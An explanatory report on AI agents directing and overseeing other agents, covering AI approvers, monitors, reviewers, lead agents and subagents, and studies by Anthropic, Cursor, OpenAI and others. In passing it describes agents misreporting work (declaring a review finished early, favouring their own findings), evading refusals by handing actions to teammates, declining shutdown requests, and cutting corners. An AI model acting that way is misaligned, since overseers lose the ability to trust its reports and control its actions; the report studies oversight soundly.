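# How far AI agents supervise or direct other AI systems, and the oversight this requires

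## What it means for one AI system to direct or supervise another

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps towards a goal it was given. The tools may let it search files, run programs, send messages or spend money. Until recently, a typical agent worked for one person, who gave it instructions and checked its actions. Many agents now work under other AI systems. One model divides a job among agents, another decides whether a command may run, and another reads the finished work before any person does. People used to do all of this, and companies have passed it to AI largely to save those people's time.

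Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. That study counted as an agent any AI system with tools that let it act, including by messaging other agents. Anthropic's earlier *Building effective agents* (December 2024) used a narrower definition. It distinguished agents, which choose their own steps as they go, from workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of model calls in advance. This difference matters for supervision because a supervisor cannot inspect an agent's steps before the agent has chosen them.

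### The agent loop

An agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. An ordinary program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool request. The model can make hundreds of tool calls before the user gets an answer.

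Anthropic gives a small example in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. A user types one line asking for a fix to some failing tests. The model requests a test run, and the output shows three failures. It then requests two files, the faulty code and the tests. Next it requests an edit to the code and another test run, and all three tests pass. Finally it writes a sentence reporting the result. The user's one line leads to four passes through the loop and five tool calls.

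The model acts on files only by writing requests, which the program carries out. Before carrying out a request, the program can stop and ask a person or another model whether to go ahead. If the request is refused, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's output, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

### How one agent starts another

An agent starts another agent with a tool call, the same way it uses any other tool. An agent that another agent starts and instructs is called a subagent. A lead agent splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. Engineers often call a lead agent an orchestrator, but some use that word for a person who runs several agents.

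According to Anthropic, the lead agent in Claude Code writes an instruction for a subagent, which normally starts with a fresh memory. The subagent can load the project's standing instructions, but it doesn't see the conversation between the lead agent and the user. It runs its own loop and returns only its last message. The files it read and the commands it tried are deliberately kept in its own record so that they don't fill the lead agent's context window.

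It also means information can be lost in both directions. A warning the user gave the lead agent reaches the subagent only if the lead agent repeats it, unless the subagent is a "fork", which starts with a copy of the whole conversation. The lead agent may further condense the subagent's report before the user sees it.

Subagents can start their own subagents, so one request can grow into a tree of agents. The model decides when to start subagents and how many. Users can cap the tree's depth, the number of agents running at once and total spending. They can also instruct the model to delegate less, but Anthropic cautions that this only influences the model, whereas the program enforces the caps whatever the model decides.

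### Four jobs one AI can do over another

Directing means setting tasks and splitting them up, as a lead agent does. The other three jobs are forms of checking that differ mainly in when the check happens.

An AI approver, instead of a person, allows or blocks another agent's action before the program carries it out. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model reviews actions that the user would otherwise have to confirm, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. The main agent works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and must ask before it does anything outside. With Auto-review, a separate agent answers these requests instead of a person, while the sandbox and its limits stay the same.

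An AI monitor reads records of what other agents did and reports suspicious behaviour to people. It does not delay the agents' work, but harm may occur before anyone reads the report.

An AI reviewer checks finished work before someone accepts it. Programmers who want to change shared code submit a "pull request" for others to review before the change is made. At OpenAI, a model reviews every internal pull request. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that an AI reviewer reads nearly all of the company's pull requests, and that the share receiving substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. The earlier figure suggests that many changes had been getting little more than a glance, though more comments do not necessarily mean that more real faults are being found.

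"AI overseer" here means any approver, monitor or reviewer. The working agent and the agent that directs it may be poor choices for this role. OpenAI argues that an agent built to finish a task is under pressure to treat a request for approval as one more obstacle, so a separate agent with a narrower job should answer it. Under Anthropic's similar rules for teams of agents, one agent cannot consent on the user's behalf, and an agent that has been refused cannot get round the refusal by passing the action to a teammate.

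A step's name is a poor guide to whether it involves any checking. In Claude Code's experimental agent teams, a teammate working in planning mode must send its plan to the lead agent's session for approval before it starts. Anthropic states that the program approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead agent reviewing it. A log of the session would therefore show the plan as approved even though nobody had read it, but the teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks.

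### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A human is in the loop when a person must agree before an action takes effect. A human is on the loop when a person watches and can step in but need not agree to each action. Humans are out of the loop when nobody does either during the work, even if someone wrote the goal beforehand or will read the result afterward.

Everyday usage of "human in the loop" is looser. IBM's *What is human-in-the-loop?* applies the phrase wherever people take part at some point in an AI workflow. The software company Red Hat has separate categories for people who set a system up before it runs and people who audit it afterwards. The news site Forkast says an AI that watches another AI does not count as a human in the loop.

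The choice of definition affects the statistics. Anthropic's autonomy study looked at nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way". A Claude model judged each call separately, and "in some way" covers much more than a person approving each action. The share of calls that a person approved must be lower, perhaps much lower.

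The same study shows people moving from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience. Newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages) against 5% for beginners. Anthropic's interpretation is that people stop approving each step and start stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible for the typical turn, which lasted about 45 seconds, but less so for someone with several agents running for hours. The interruption rate also does not measure how closely people were watching between interruptions.

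All of this is evidence about people managing agents. Agents managing agents are a different matter, and there is much less data on them.

### Five questions for placing a system

Any arrangement of people and agents can be described by who sets the goal, who splits it into parts, who approves actions, who checks the result and who can stop the work. In each case, the answer may be a person, an AI system, a fixed rule or nobody.

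Fixed rules provide more of the control than one might expect. A user of Claude Code can list commands that always run or never run, and a spending cap will end a session without anyone having to decide. The question of who can stop an agent also deserves more care than it usually gets. In Claude Code's agent teams, a lead agent can ask a teammate to shut down, but the teammate may decline and give a reason, while the user can stop it with a keystroke. When agents start other agents, the same questions apply at every level, because a subagent gets its goal from the lead agent, and that goal may differ from what the person intended.

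### One task in three arrangements

*The future of agentic coding* (Osmani, 2026) compares two ways for a software engineer to build a feature that touches several parts of a program. The engineer can steer one agent through the parts in turn, or give the parts to several agents and collect the results. The example below adapts that case and adds a lead agent.

Suppose an online shop wants to add a wish list. The job has five parts: the database, the server code, the web pages, the tests and the documentation. It takes 40 actions that edit files or run commands, however the parts are shared out. These numbers are invented, and a real team of agents would probably need extra actions to coordinate, but keeping the total fixed shows the effect of each change in arrangement.

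A single agent in Claude Code's Manual mode can read files without permission, but the program stops for approval before most edits and commands. For a task with five parts and 40 actions that need approval, the person makes 48 decisions: setting the goal, deciding how to split it, approving each action, checking each part as it comes, and accepting the whole.

If a lead agent and five subagents replace the single agent, the lead agent splits the job and reviews the parts. The person still sets the goal, approves 40 actions and accepts the result, for a total of 42 decisions. The approvals are harder to judge because they come from five pieces of work at once and follow a plan the person did not make. According to Anthropic, each request appears in the person's main session with the name of the subagent that made it. Subagents can ask the person for permission but cannot ask other questions.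 If the person tires of the requests and approves one for the rest of the session, that approval covers every agent in the session.

The final arrangement adds an AI approver and an AI reviewer. In auto mode, a fixed rule allows most edits inside the project folder, and the approver judges nearly everything else. The approver also checks the lead agent's instruction to each subagent before the subagent starts, and the subagent's full record of actions when it finishes. The person makes two decisions, setting the goal and accepting the result. Acceptance stays with the person because, under Anthropic's guidance on code review, the AI reviewer's findings neither approve nor block a change, and because auto mode by default blocks an agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. A firm could change both settings.

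| | One agent | Lead agent and five subagents | AI approver and AI reviewer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the goal | Person | Person | Person |
| Splits it | Person | Lead agent | Lead agent |
| Approves actions | Person | Person | Fixed rule and AI approver |
| Checks the result | Person | Lead agent, then person | Lead agent and AI reviewer, then person |
| Can stop the work | Person | Person | Person; the approver can block single actions |
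| Decisions left to the person | 48 | 42 | 2, plus any the approver hands back |

After the approver blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the person to decide. If the session is unattended, nobody can answer, so the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

On this count the lead agent saves the person six decisions and the approver saves forty, but the six may well matter more. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission requests they see but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve carelessly. Still, people seem to make many of their real decisions when they review an agent's plan, and a lead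 agent takes over those decisions.

The arrangement in the last column of the table is no longer unusual. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. The pressure to adopt it comes from the amount of code to review. When Anthropic announced the AI reviewer, it reported that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that review had become the bottleneck.

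But the person with two decisions left has to trust the AI approver with the other 46, and it is easier to see when the approver is too strict than when it is too lenient. Claude Code lists the actions that the approver recently blocked, so a user can check whether any should have been allowed. An action that it wrongly allowed isn't listed and looks like every other action that went through. To find those mistakes, people have to test the approver with dangerous commands or review a sample of the actions it allowed. Otherwise, they learn of a mistake only if someone later finds the damage.

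## Lead agents and subagents: Anthropic's research system and larger agent teams

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes how the company built Research, a feature of its Claude assistant that answers questions by searching the web and the user's own documents. It gives an unusually full account of a lead agent at work, including what went wrong.

### How the research system works

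Suppose a user asks for a list of companies that make AI agents. The lead agent plans its approach and saves the plan outside its context window, because the program truncates the context beyond 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the plan might be lost. The lead agent then writes a brief for each part of the search and starts several subagents at once, usually three to five. Each subagent searches, evaluates the results, searches again and reports back.

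The lead agent reads the subagents' reports and decides whether they answer the question. If they don't, it revises the plan or starts more subagents. Once it has enough information, it assembles the findings and passes them to another agent, which matches the claims to sources. The user then receives the finished report.

In Anthropic's research system, the user writes the question and reads the answer, and the lead agent decides everything else, including how to divide the work and when to stop. Someone who commissioned the same work from a team of human researchers would normally have a say in those two decisions.

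Some early versions of Anthropic's research system started 50 subagents for a simple question or kept looking for sources that did not exist. Others wrote briefs that were too short. One told its subagents little more than to research the semiconductor shortage. The subagents had no way to coordinate, so each guessed what the brief meant. One looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's searches on 2025 supply chains.

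The engineers fixed this mainly by rewriting the lead agent's standing instructions, which now required it to give every subagent an objective, a format for the report, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. The model could split up a question but was poor at judging how much work the question deserved, so the engineers also wrote rules about effort: one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

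The lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish and could not steer them while they worked. Even with a good brief, a subagent that misread its task would therefore continue to the end, and one slow subagent could delay the whole job.

Anthropic tested the system by having another model grade its answers for accuracy, citations, completeness and source quality. But it was human testers who noticed that the agents kept choosing content farms (websites written to rank high in search results) over academic papers and personal blogs.

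### What the 90.2% gain measures

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a lone Opus 4 by 90.2%. This is a relative difference, so if the lone agent had scored 40 points, the team would have scored about 76. Anthropic did not publish the actual scores.

For one question, the agents had to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing up the search, while the lone agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Anthropic also reports that running subagents and searches in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

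The team used far more tokens, though. By Anthropic's figures, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic thinks this greater token use is the main reason that teams do better. In its analysis of scores on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation.

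So it is unclear how much of the 90.2% gap came from having one agent direct others. A lone agent given four times as many tokens might have closed much of the gap, or it might have filled its context window before it could use the extra ones.

### Lone agents and teams on the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from Google and MIT, compared a lone agent with four kinds of team, giving all five arrangements the same tools, prompts and amount of computation. The teams were independent agents whose outputs a program joined together, subagents under a central coordinator, agents debating as equals, and subagents that had a coordinator but could also talk to one another. The researchers ran each arrangement with nine models on six sets of tasks. This made 260 configurations rather than 270, because one model was unavailable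 for two of the sets.

The table shows average success rates, and how far each kind of team did better or worse than the lone agent in relative terms.

| Task | Lone agent | With a coordinator | Change with a coordinator | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | −1% | −11% |
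| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 51% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | −19% | +2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −50% | −70% |

The financial questions suited a team because they divided easily into separate tasks. One subagent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In the video game Minecraft, the agents had to craft objects, and each step depended on the one before. A lone agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. In a team, the coordinator would give the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed to be a separate task.

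Using a coordinator improved results almost not at all on web research, the task closest to Anthropic's. The models and questions were different, so this doesn't refute Anthropic's figure, but it suggests that much of the 90.2% gain came from using more tokens. The test also put teams at some disadvantage, because the budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per trial, which a team had to divide among its agents and also use for their messages.

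Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. Teams rarely helped once a lone agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, which the researchers consider their most robust finding. By that rule, teams become less useful on any given task as models improve, although people tend to give better models harder tasks.

In the study, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and teams with a coordinator by a factor of 4.4. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, which the researchers estimated from the agents' records. The differences in wrong answers were much smaller. On average, the lone agent failed 53% of tasks, teams with a coordinator 54% and independent agents 63%.

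A coordinator did catch some kinds of mistake. The rate at which agents overlooked facts they had already established was 24.1% when they worked independently and 8.3% under a coordinator, which checked the subagents' reasoning before combining it. Because the coordinator both manages the subagents and reviews their work, only the user is left to notice the coordinator's own mistakes.

### Cursor's coding teams

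Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran hundreds of agents on a single program. Its first design, described in Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), had no lead agent. Agents of equal rank shared a file that listed what each was doing, and an agent had to lock the file before claiming a task. Agents left the file locked or wrote in it without locking it, and they spent so long waiting that twenty of them did the work of two or three. Removing the locks reduced the waiting, but without a lead agent, the agents made small, safe changes and none took on the hard parts.

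Cursor then gave the agents different roles. Planners read the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Workers did one task each, without talking to other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. A team organised this way spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote more than a million lines of code.

The checking roles did not last. Cursor had at first included an "integrator", an agent that every change had to pass through, but dropped it because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, reports that Cursor dropped the judge too. Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be correct, because a single typo could halt the team while many agents tried to fix it. It accepted a small, steady rate of errors and recommended a clean-up before release.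 The integrator held up the work even though it was an AI, and any single reviewer would probably do the same if hundreds of agents had to wait for it.

Nobody intervened once the browser run had started, so the opening instructions mattered a great deal. Cursor had asked for "spec implementation", meaning that the browser should follow the published standards for web pages, and agents worked at length on features that few sites use. An early version had a design that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin attributes to the original specification. In July 2026 he conceded that the finished browser "fell far short of polished software".

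That admission comes from Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, which also describes a redesigned team and a better test. Cursor gave the old and new teams the 835-page manual of SQLite, a widely used database program, and had them write the program from scratch. It graded the results with millions of database queries that the agents did not know about. After four hours, the new teams passed between 73% and 85% of the test, and the old teams passed between 11% and 77%. Every version of the new team later reached 100%.

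The old team failed largely because it was poorly managed. In one run it saved 68,000 changes in two hours, roughly 70 times the new team's pace with the same model, which made the worse team look more productive. It also ran into more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' edits. Its planners duplicated one another's work, and the program ended up with three separate packages for handling database queries.

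In the new design, planners make the design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents, and a neutral agent settles conflicts between edits. Cursor also brought back AI reviewers and tried several kinds. Some saw the worker's whole record, some saw only its output, and some ran on a different model. The aim was to avoid correlated errors, where two models tend to make mistakes on the same cases and so don't catch each other's. Lin suspects that the reviewers contributed a lot to the quality of the runs, but Cursor changed many things at once and reported no separate test of the reviewers.

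At the end, Cursor's staff checked the code and the record of each run for cheating and shortcuts. But when Cursor published one of the databases, Lin wrote that it looked great on an "initial glance" and that the company had not done a deeper manual analysis.

The experiment also suggests that a strong planner matters more than strong workers. The cheapest run, which used a strong model as planner and an inexpensive one as worker, cost $1,339, while the most expensive cost $10,565 for similar quality. In web research, however, Kim and colleagues found that strong subagents mattered more than a strong coordinator. Perhaps a good planner can make the hard decisions in a coding project in advance, whereas an agent searching the web has to judge each page as it comes up.

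### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI used a much larger team in September 2026, when about 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. The agents proved that, under these equations, a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes who did what.

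People chose several famous problems and gave different versions of each to different groups of agents. For example, some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove it. Agents could exchange messages within their group. OpenAI does not describe how the agents divided the work within a group, or whether some agents led others.

People also redirected the effort as it went on. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from other problems and gave them the new result. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had received such guidance. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium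 Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the mathematicians' direction, which seems fair.

For an earlier proof, people left more of the division of work to the model. They told it to delegate its tasks to as many as 64 agents, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*.

The researchers on the Navier–Stokes run could not have followed the agents directly. The agents worked for about 88 hours before they found the proof, and they sent 2.7 million messages about the problem, an average of eight or nine every second. Even the decision about which ideas to pass on relied partly on an AI's summary of the agents' work.

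The result could be checked because of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. People then mainly had to make sure that the formal statement matched the original problem, and they could trust the proof without knowing how the agents had arrived at it. Few other kinds of work allow this. Cursor's hidden database test comes closest, but a program can pass every query in a test and still fail on something the test leaves out.

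Lean also can't show where an idea came from. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports on the argument over credit that followed. Two mathematicians, one of them an Anthropic employee, had solved a related problem, and a rumour about their work had prompted OpenAI's effort. OpenAI stated that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. The company thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

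Axios reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that these would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of the tokens, or $6.5 million at the same price.

### How large a team can usefully grow

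Teams of this size seem hard to square with the finding of Kim and colleagues that agents run short of budget for their own reasoning beyond three or four to a team. In their experiments the total number of turns T grew with the number of agents n roughly as

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, ten agents would need about 157 turns in total, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. If the budget stays the same, coordination soon uses most of it.

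A later study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), puts the best team size somewhat higher, at least for building web applications. Teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent. In larger teams each agent used more, so total token use grew faster than the number of agents. This comparison covers only token use, however, and a larger team might still be worthwhile if it finishes sooner or does better work.

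Cursor and OpenAI avoided these limits mostly by increasing their budgets as their agent teams grew. Cursor also reduced communication between agents. Its workers reported to the planner that had requested the task and never to one another, so each new worker added one report to read instead of an exchange with every other agent.

### What the person at the top can see

Anthropic has turned its 2025 design into products. Its Managed Agents service runs agents for other companies and keeps a lasting log of each session outside the model's context window, according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced that developers could have a lead agent delegate to specialist agents, each with its own model, instructions and tools. The lead agent can check on a subagent partway through a job, which the lead agent in the 2025 research system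 could not do. Developers can also add a grader, an AI reviewer that compares the output with a written standard and sends it back for another attempt if it falls short.

Netflix uses such a team to find recurring problems in the logs of hundreds of software builds. At Spiral, a writing service, the lead agent is a small Claude model that talks to the customer and delegates the drafting to a more powerful one.

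According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, an agent can now also delegate by writing a program that runs other agents. Anthropic calls this a dynamic workflow. Its *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes runs with tens to hundreds of subagents, some of which try to refute others' findings. The programmer Jarred Sumner used workflows to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. They produced about 750,000 lines of code in eleven days, and two AI reviewers checked each file. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* puts the cost at about $165,000.

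Workflows partly remedy the weaknesses of a single agent on a long job. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) lists several. An agent may declare a security review finished after 35 of 50 items, or favour its own findings when it has to judge them. It may also lose track of the goal, because each time the program summarises a long conversation, it can omit a restriction such as "don't do X".

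All these products keep detailed records but show users a much shorter version. The main view of a Managed Agents session shows when each subagent starts and finishes. Anthropic explains that a developer has to open a subagent's separate thread to see its reasoning and tool calls. Before a dynamic workflow starts, Claude Code may list the planned phases and let the user read the script, but in unattended runs a fixed rule or an AI approver can let the workflow start instead. According to Anthropic, the built-in research workflow delivers one report at the end, which omits claims that other agents have refuted. The report does list claims that the agents were unable to check. If an agent wrongly refutes a true claim, the user can't tell from the report that the claim was ever made.

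So the quality of the result depends heavily on the lead agent's briefs and its summary. Suppose a user asks for a market report that doesn't rely on companies' own sales figures, and the lead agent leaves that restriction out of the brief. The subagent finds the companies' figures, reports them accurately and cites them properly. An AI reviewer that compares the work with the brief passes it, and the lead agent writes a clear summary. The error is in the brief, so the user would have to compare the brief with the original request to find it.

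The summary can also drop a subagent's warning that its only source looked unreliable. The warning would still be in the subagent's record, but a user who reads a confident summary has little reason to look there.

Developers have found some partial remedies. In its 2025 account, Anthropic recommended having subagents save their work as files and pass the lead agent a reference, to avoid a "game of telephone" in which information is lost with each retelling. Cursor's workers had to include their concerns and any departures from the task in their reports to the planner. When the AI approver in Claude Code's auto mode reviews the actions of a workflow's subagent, it does not count the brief from the workflow's script as a request from the user, so a brief that wrongly claims the user's permission should carry less weight.

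A subagent in the market report example still wouldn't know about the missing restriction. Separating the agents' conversations doesn't limit the damage they can do, either. Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions* notes that all agents in a Managed Agents session share the same files and access credentials. A subagent with a bad brief can therefore reach whatever the lead agent can.

The quickest check is probably for a person to read the briefs. Five subagents have five briefs, which take far less time to read than a record of everything the subagents did. But companies and their customers are adding agents because they want to spend less time on this kind of checking. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports that people running many agents get held up by managing, planning and reviewing, and that some have written scripts for Devins to manage other Devins. OpenAI's Symphony, which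 hands out coding tasks to agents, addresses the same problem. With hundreds of agents, a person can read only a sample of the briefs and has to leave the rest unread or have another AI read them. There is already a proposal to ban swarms of agents altogether.

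## Human attention as the bottleneck: Anthropic's study of its own staff

A company that runs hundreds of agents soon has more output than its staff can read. Anthropic has tried to measure this problem among its own employees, and *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) concludes that human attention has become the bottleneck for what the company's agents produce. Nearly all of the evidence is about people managing agents, although some employees have started to delegate that management to agents too.

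The researchers used employment records, logs of AI use, staff surveys, calendars, Slack activity and counts of output in several jobs, and interviewed 17 employees. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains how the researchers defined each measure and notes that Anthropic released only charts and aggregate figures. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the results.

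Anthropic also sells the agents it is studying, and a finding that only slow humans are holding them back is good advertising. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that, shortly before a possible stock market listing, researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and how it was framed. Still, the figures are specific enough to examine, and some are not very flattering.

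### Six agent-hours for every employee hour

By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were running six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1.

An agent-hour in this study is an hour of running time in a session that an employee started and directed. The researchers counted each subagent's time separately, so ten subagents that each run for half an hour add five hours to the lead agent's own time. They included time when tools were running and excluded waits of more than 30 minutes. They estimated employees' working hours by multiplying headcount by 40 hours a week, rather than measuring them.

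The ratio depends on these choices. If Anthropic's employees really work 60 hours a week, it falls to four to one. It would be higher if it included fully autonomous agents, which run without an employee directing them.

That omission probably explains why sources disagree about when agents overtook people. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives March 2026 for both kinds of agent combined. Bot Mutiny, relying on the Guardian, gives May, which may be when the agents that employees direct overtook people on their own.

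An hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's. An agent can write in a minute what would take an engineer an afternoon, but it can also spend an hour on a slow test. Agent-hours are therefore a reasonable guide to how much activity employees are nominally in charge of, but a poor guide to how much work gets done.

### How much more the staff produced

The researchers counted output. Commits per engineer (saved batches of code changes) rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level in about six months. Data scientists ran more database queries, lawyers got through more contracts and sales staff closed more deals. One account executive estimated that Claude had automated about 20% of their routine work.

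Anthropic tripled in size over the year and its revenue soared, so lawyers, for example, would have had more contracts to process in any case. To separate the effect of agents from the effect of growth, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not yet done so. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The method, known as two-way fixed effects, has this simplest form:

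output of engineer *i* in month *t* = *aᵢ* + *mₜ* + *b* × (1 if *i* has adopted agents by then, otherwise 0) + error

Here *aᵢ* is how much that engineer usually produces, and *mₜ* is the effect of anything that affected everybody in that month, such as a deadline or a new model. After accounting for both, *b* is the estimated effect of adopting agents. The researchers found that engineers produced significantly more code after they adopted agents.

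They add that engineers did not adopt agents at random, which is a serious limitation. If an engineer spent the spring designing a system and started using agents in the month they began building it, their commits would have jumped anyway, and neither *aᵢ* nor *mₜ* would account for the jump. The 74 may also be unusual. One employee described constant pressure at Anthropic to use Claude for everything, and engineers who resisted it may have had reasons connected with their work.

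The researchers note that more code is not necessarily better code, so they also checked its quality. They compared agent-written and handwritten code that the same person had committed to the same directory in the same month. They measured how much of each people deleted within 90 days, how much they removed in bug fixes, and how often they reversed a change outright. They also counted signs of corner-cutting, such as comments that switch off automatic warnings and notes to fix something later. The rates of deletion and reversal did not differ significantly between the two kinds of code.

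This comparison is careful, but it can miss faults, because somebody has to notice a fault before deleting the code that contains it. If engineers look less closely at agents' code than at their own, faults in the agents' code will survive longer and the code will look better than it is. Even if the true fault rate is the same, five times as many commits of similar size would contain about five times as many faults.

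Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and compared their answers with records of merged pull requests (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). In June 2026 the company reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as two years earlier, and that AI had written more than 80% of the code they merged, according to *Claude Writes 80% of Anthropic's Code*. Anthropic said the eightfold figure overstated the productivity gain, which its employees estimated at about four times.

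| Published | Gain | What Anthropic measured |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 50% | Employees' estimates of their own productivity gain |
| December 2025 | 67% | Merged pull requests per engineer per day, on adopting Claude Code |
| June 2026 | 8 times | Code per engineer per quarter, against two years earlier |
| June 2026 | About 4 times | Employees' own estimate |
| October 2026 | 5.1 times | Commits per engineer, against December 2025 |

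In both years the employees' estimate was lower than the count. One reason may be that employees now use agents for work that hardly seemed worth the effort before. In the 2025 survey, they said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, including dashboards and other nice-to-have tools. That work adds as much code as any other, but probably less value. Even the employees' estimates may be too high. The research nonprofit METR found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI was helping them on code they knew well.

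Commits are an especially weak measure of agents' work, because the worse team in Cursor's SQLite experiment made far more of them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's agents behave like that, but a good deal of a fivefold rise in commits could come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

### Reading it all would take 424 hours a week

The researchers then estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote. They converted the output tokens from each department's interactive sessions to words, at 0.75 words per token, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the results for four groups. The last two columns of the table are calculated backwards from the hours.

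| Department | Hours of reading per week | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 180,000 | 240,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 390,000 | 520,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 645,000 | 860,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 6.4 million | 8.5 million |

For an engineer, 424 hours of reading at 250 words a minute comes to about 6.4 million words, or 8.5 million tokens at 0.75 words per token. A week has only 168 hours, and an engineer who spent 40 of them only reading would get through about 9% of the output.

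Nobody needs to read all of an agent's output, which includes requests to open files and run commands, and code that the agent rewrites ten minutes later. But the figure of 424 hours per engineer assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is for ordinary prose, and checking code is slower. If only a tenth of the output mattered and an engineer read it at half that speed, it would still take 85 hours.

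The 43 hours in finance may be the more worrying figure. Engineers can test code they haven't read, but much of what an agent writes for an accountant or a lawyer has no equivalent test, so somebody has to read it to know whether it is right. According to Wilmers and colleagues, non-technical employees as a whole would need about half their working week to read what their agents produce. These employees presumably skim or skip much of it.

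### What the 80% waiting time includes

The study's best-known figure is that agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. The Fortune article *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives this as a share of elapsed session time, but its one-line description gives it as a share of session delays.

These are very different claims. If a 100-minute session included 20 minutes of delays and a person caused 80% of that delay, the agent would have waited for them for only 16 minutes. The detailed summaries by Park and 华尔街见闻 both describe a share of session time, and Hochstein also took the study to mean that agents spend more time waiting than working. The body of the Fortune article therefore has the right wording.

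Whether the 80% figure counts nights and meetings makes a bigger difference. Suppose an agent works from four until six in the evening and then asks a question, which its user answers at nine the next morning. The agent has waited for 15 of the session's 17 hours, or 88%. If the 80% figure excludes waits of more than 30 minutes, as the count of agent-hours does, this session adds no waiting. The figure would then reflect only short gaps during the working day, which would be good evidence that people can't keep up. If it includes long waits, much of the waiting may have happened while people were asleep.

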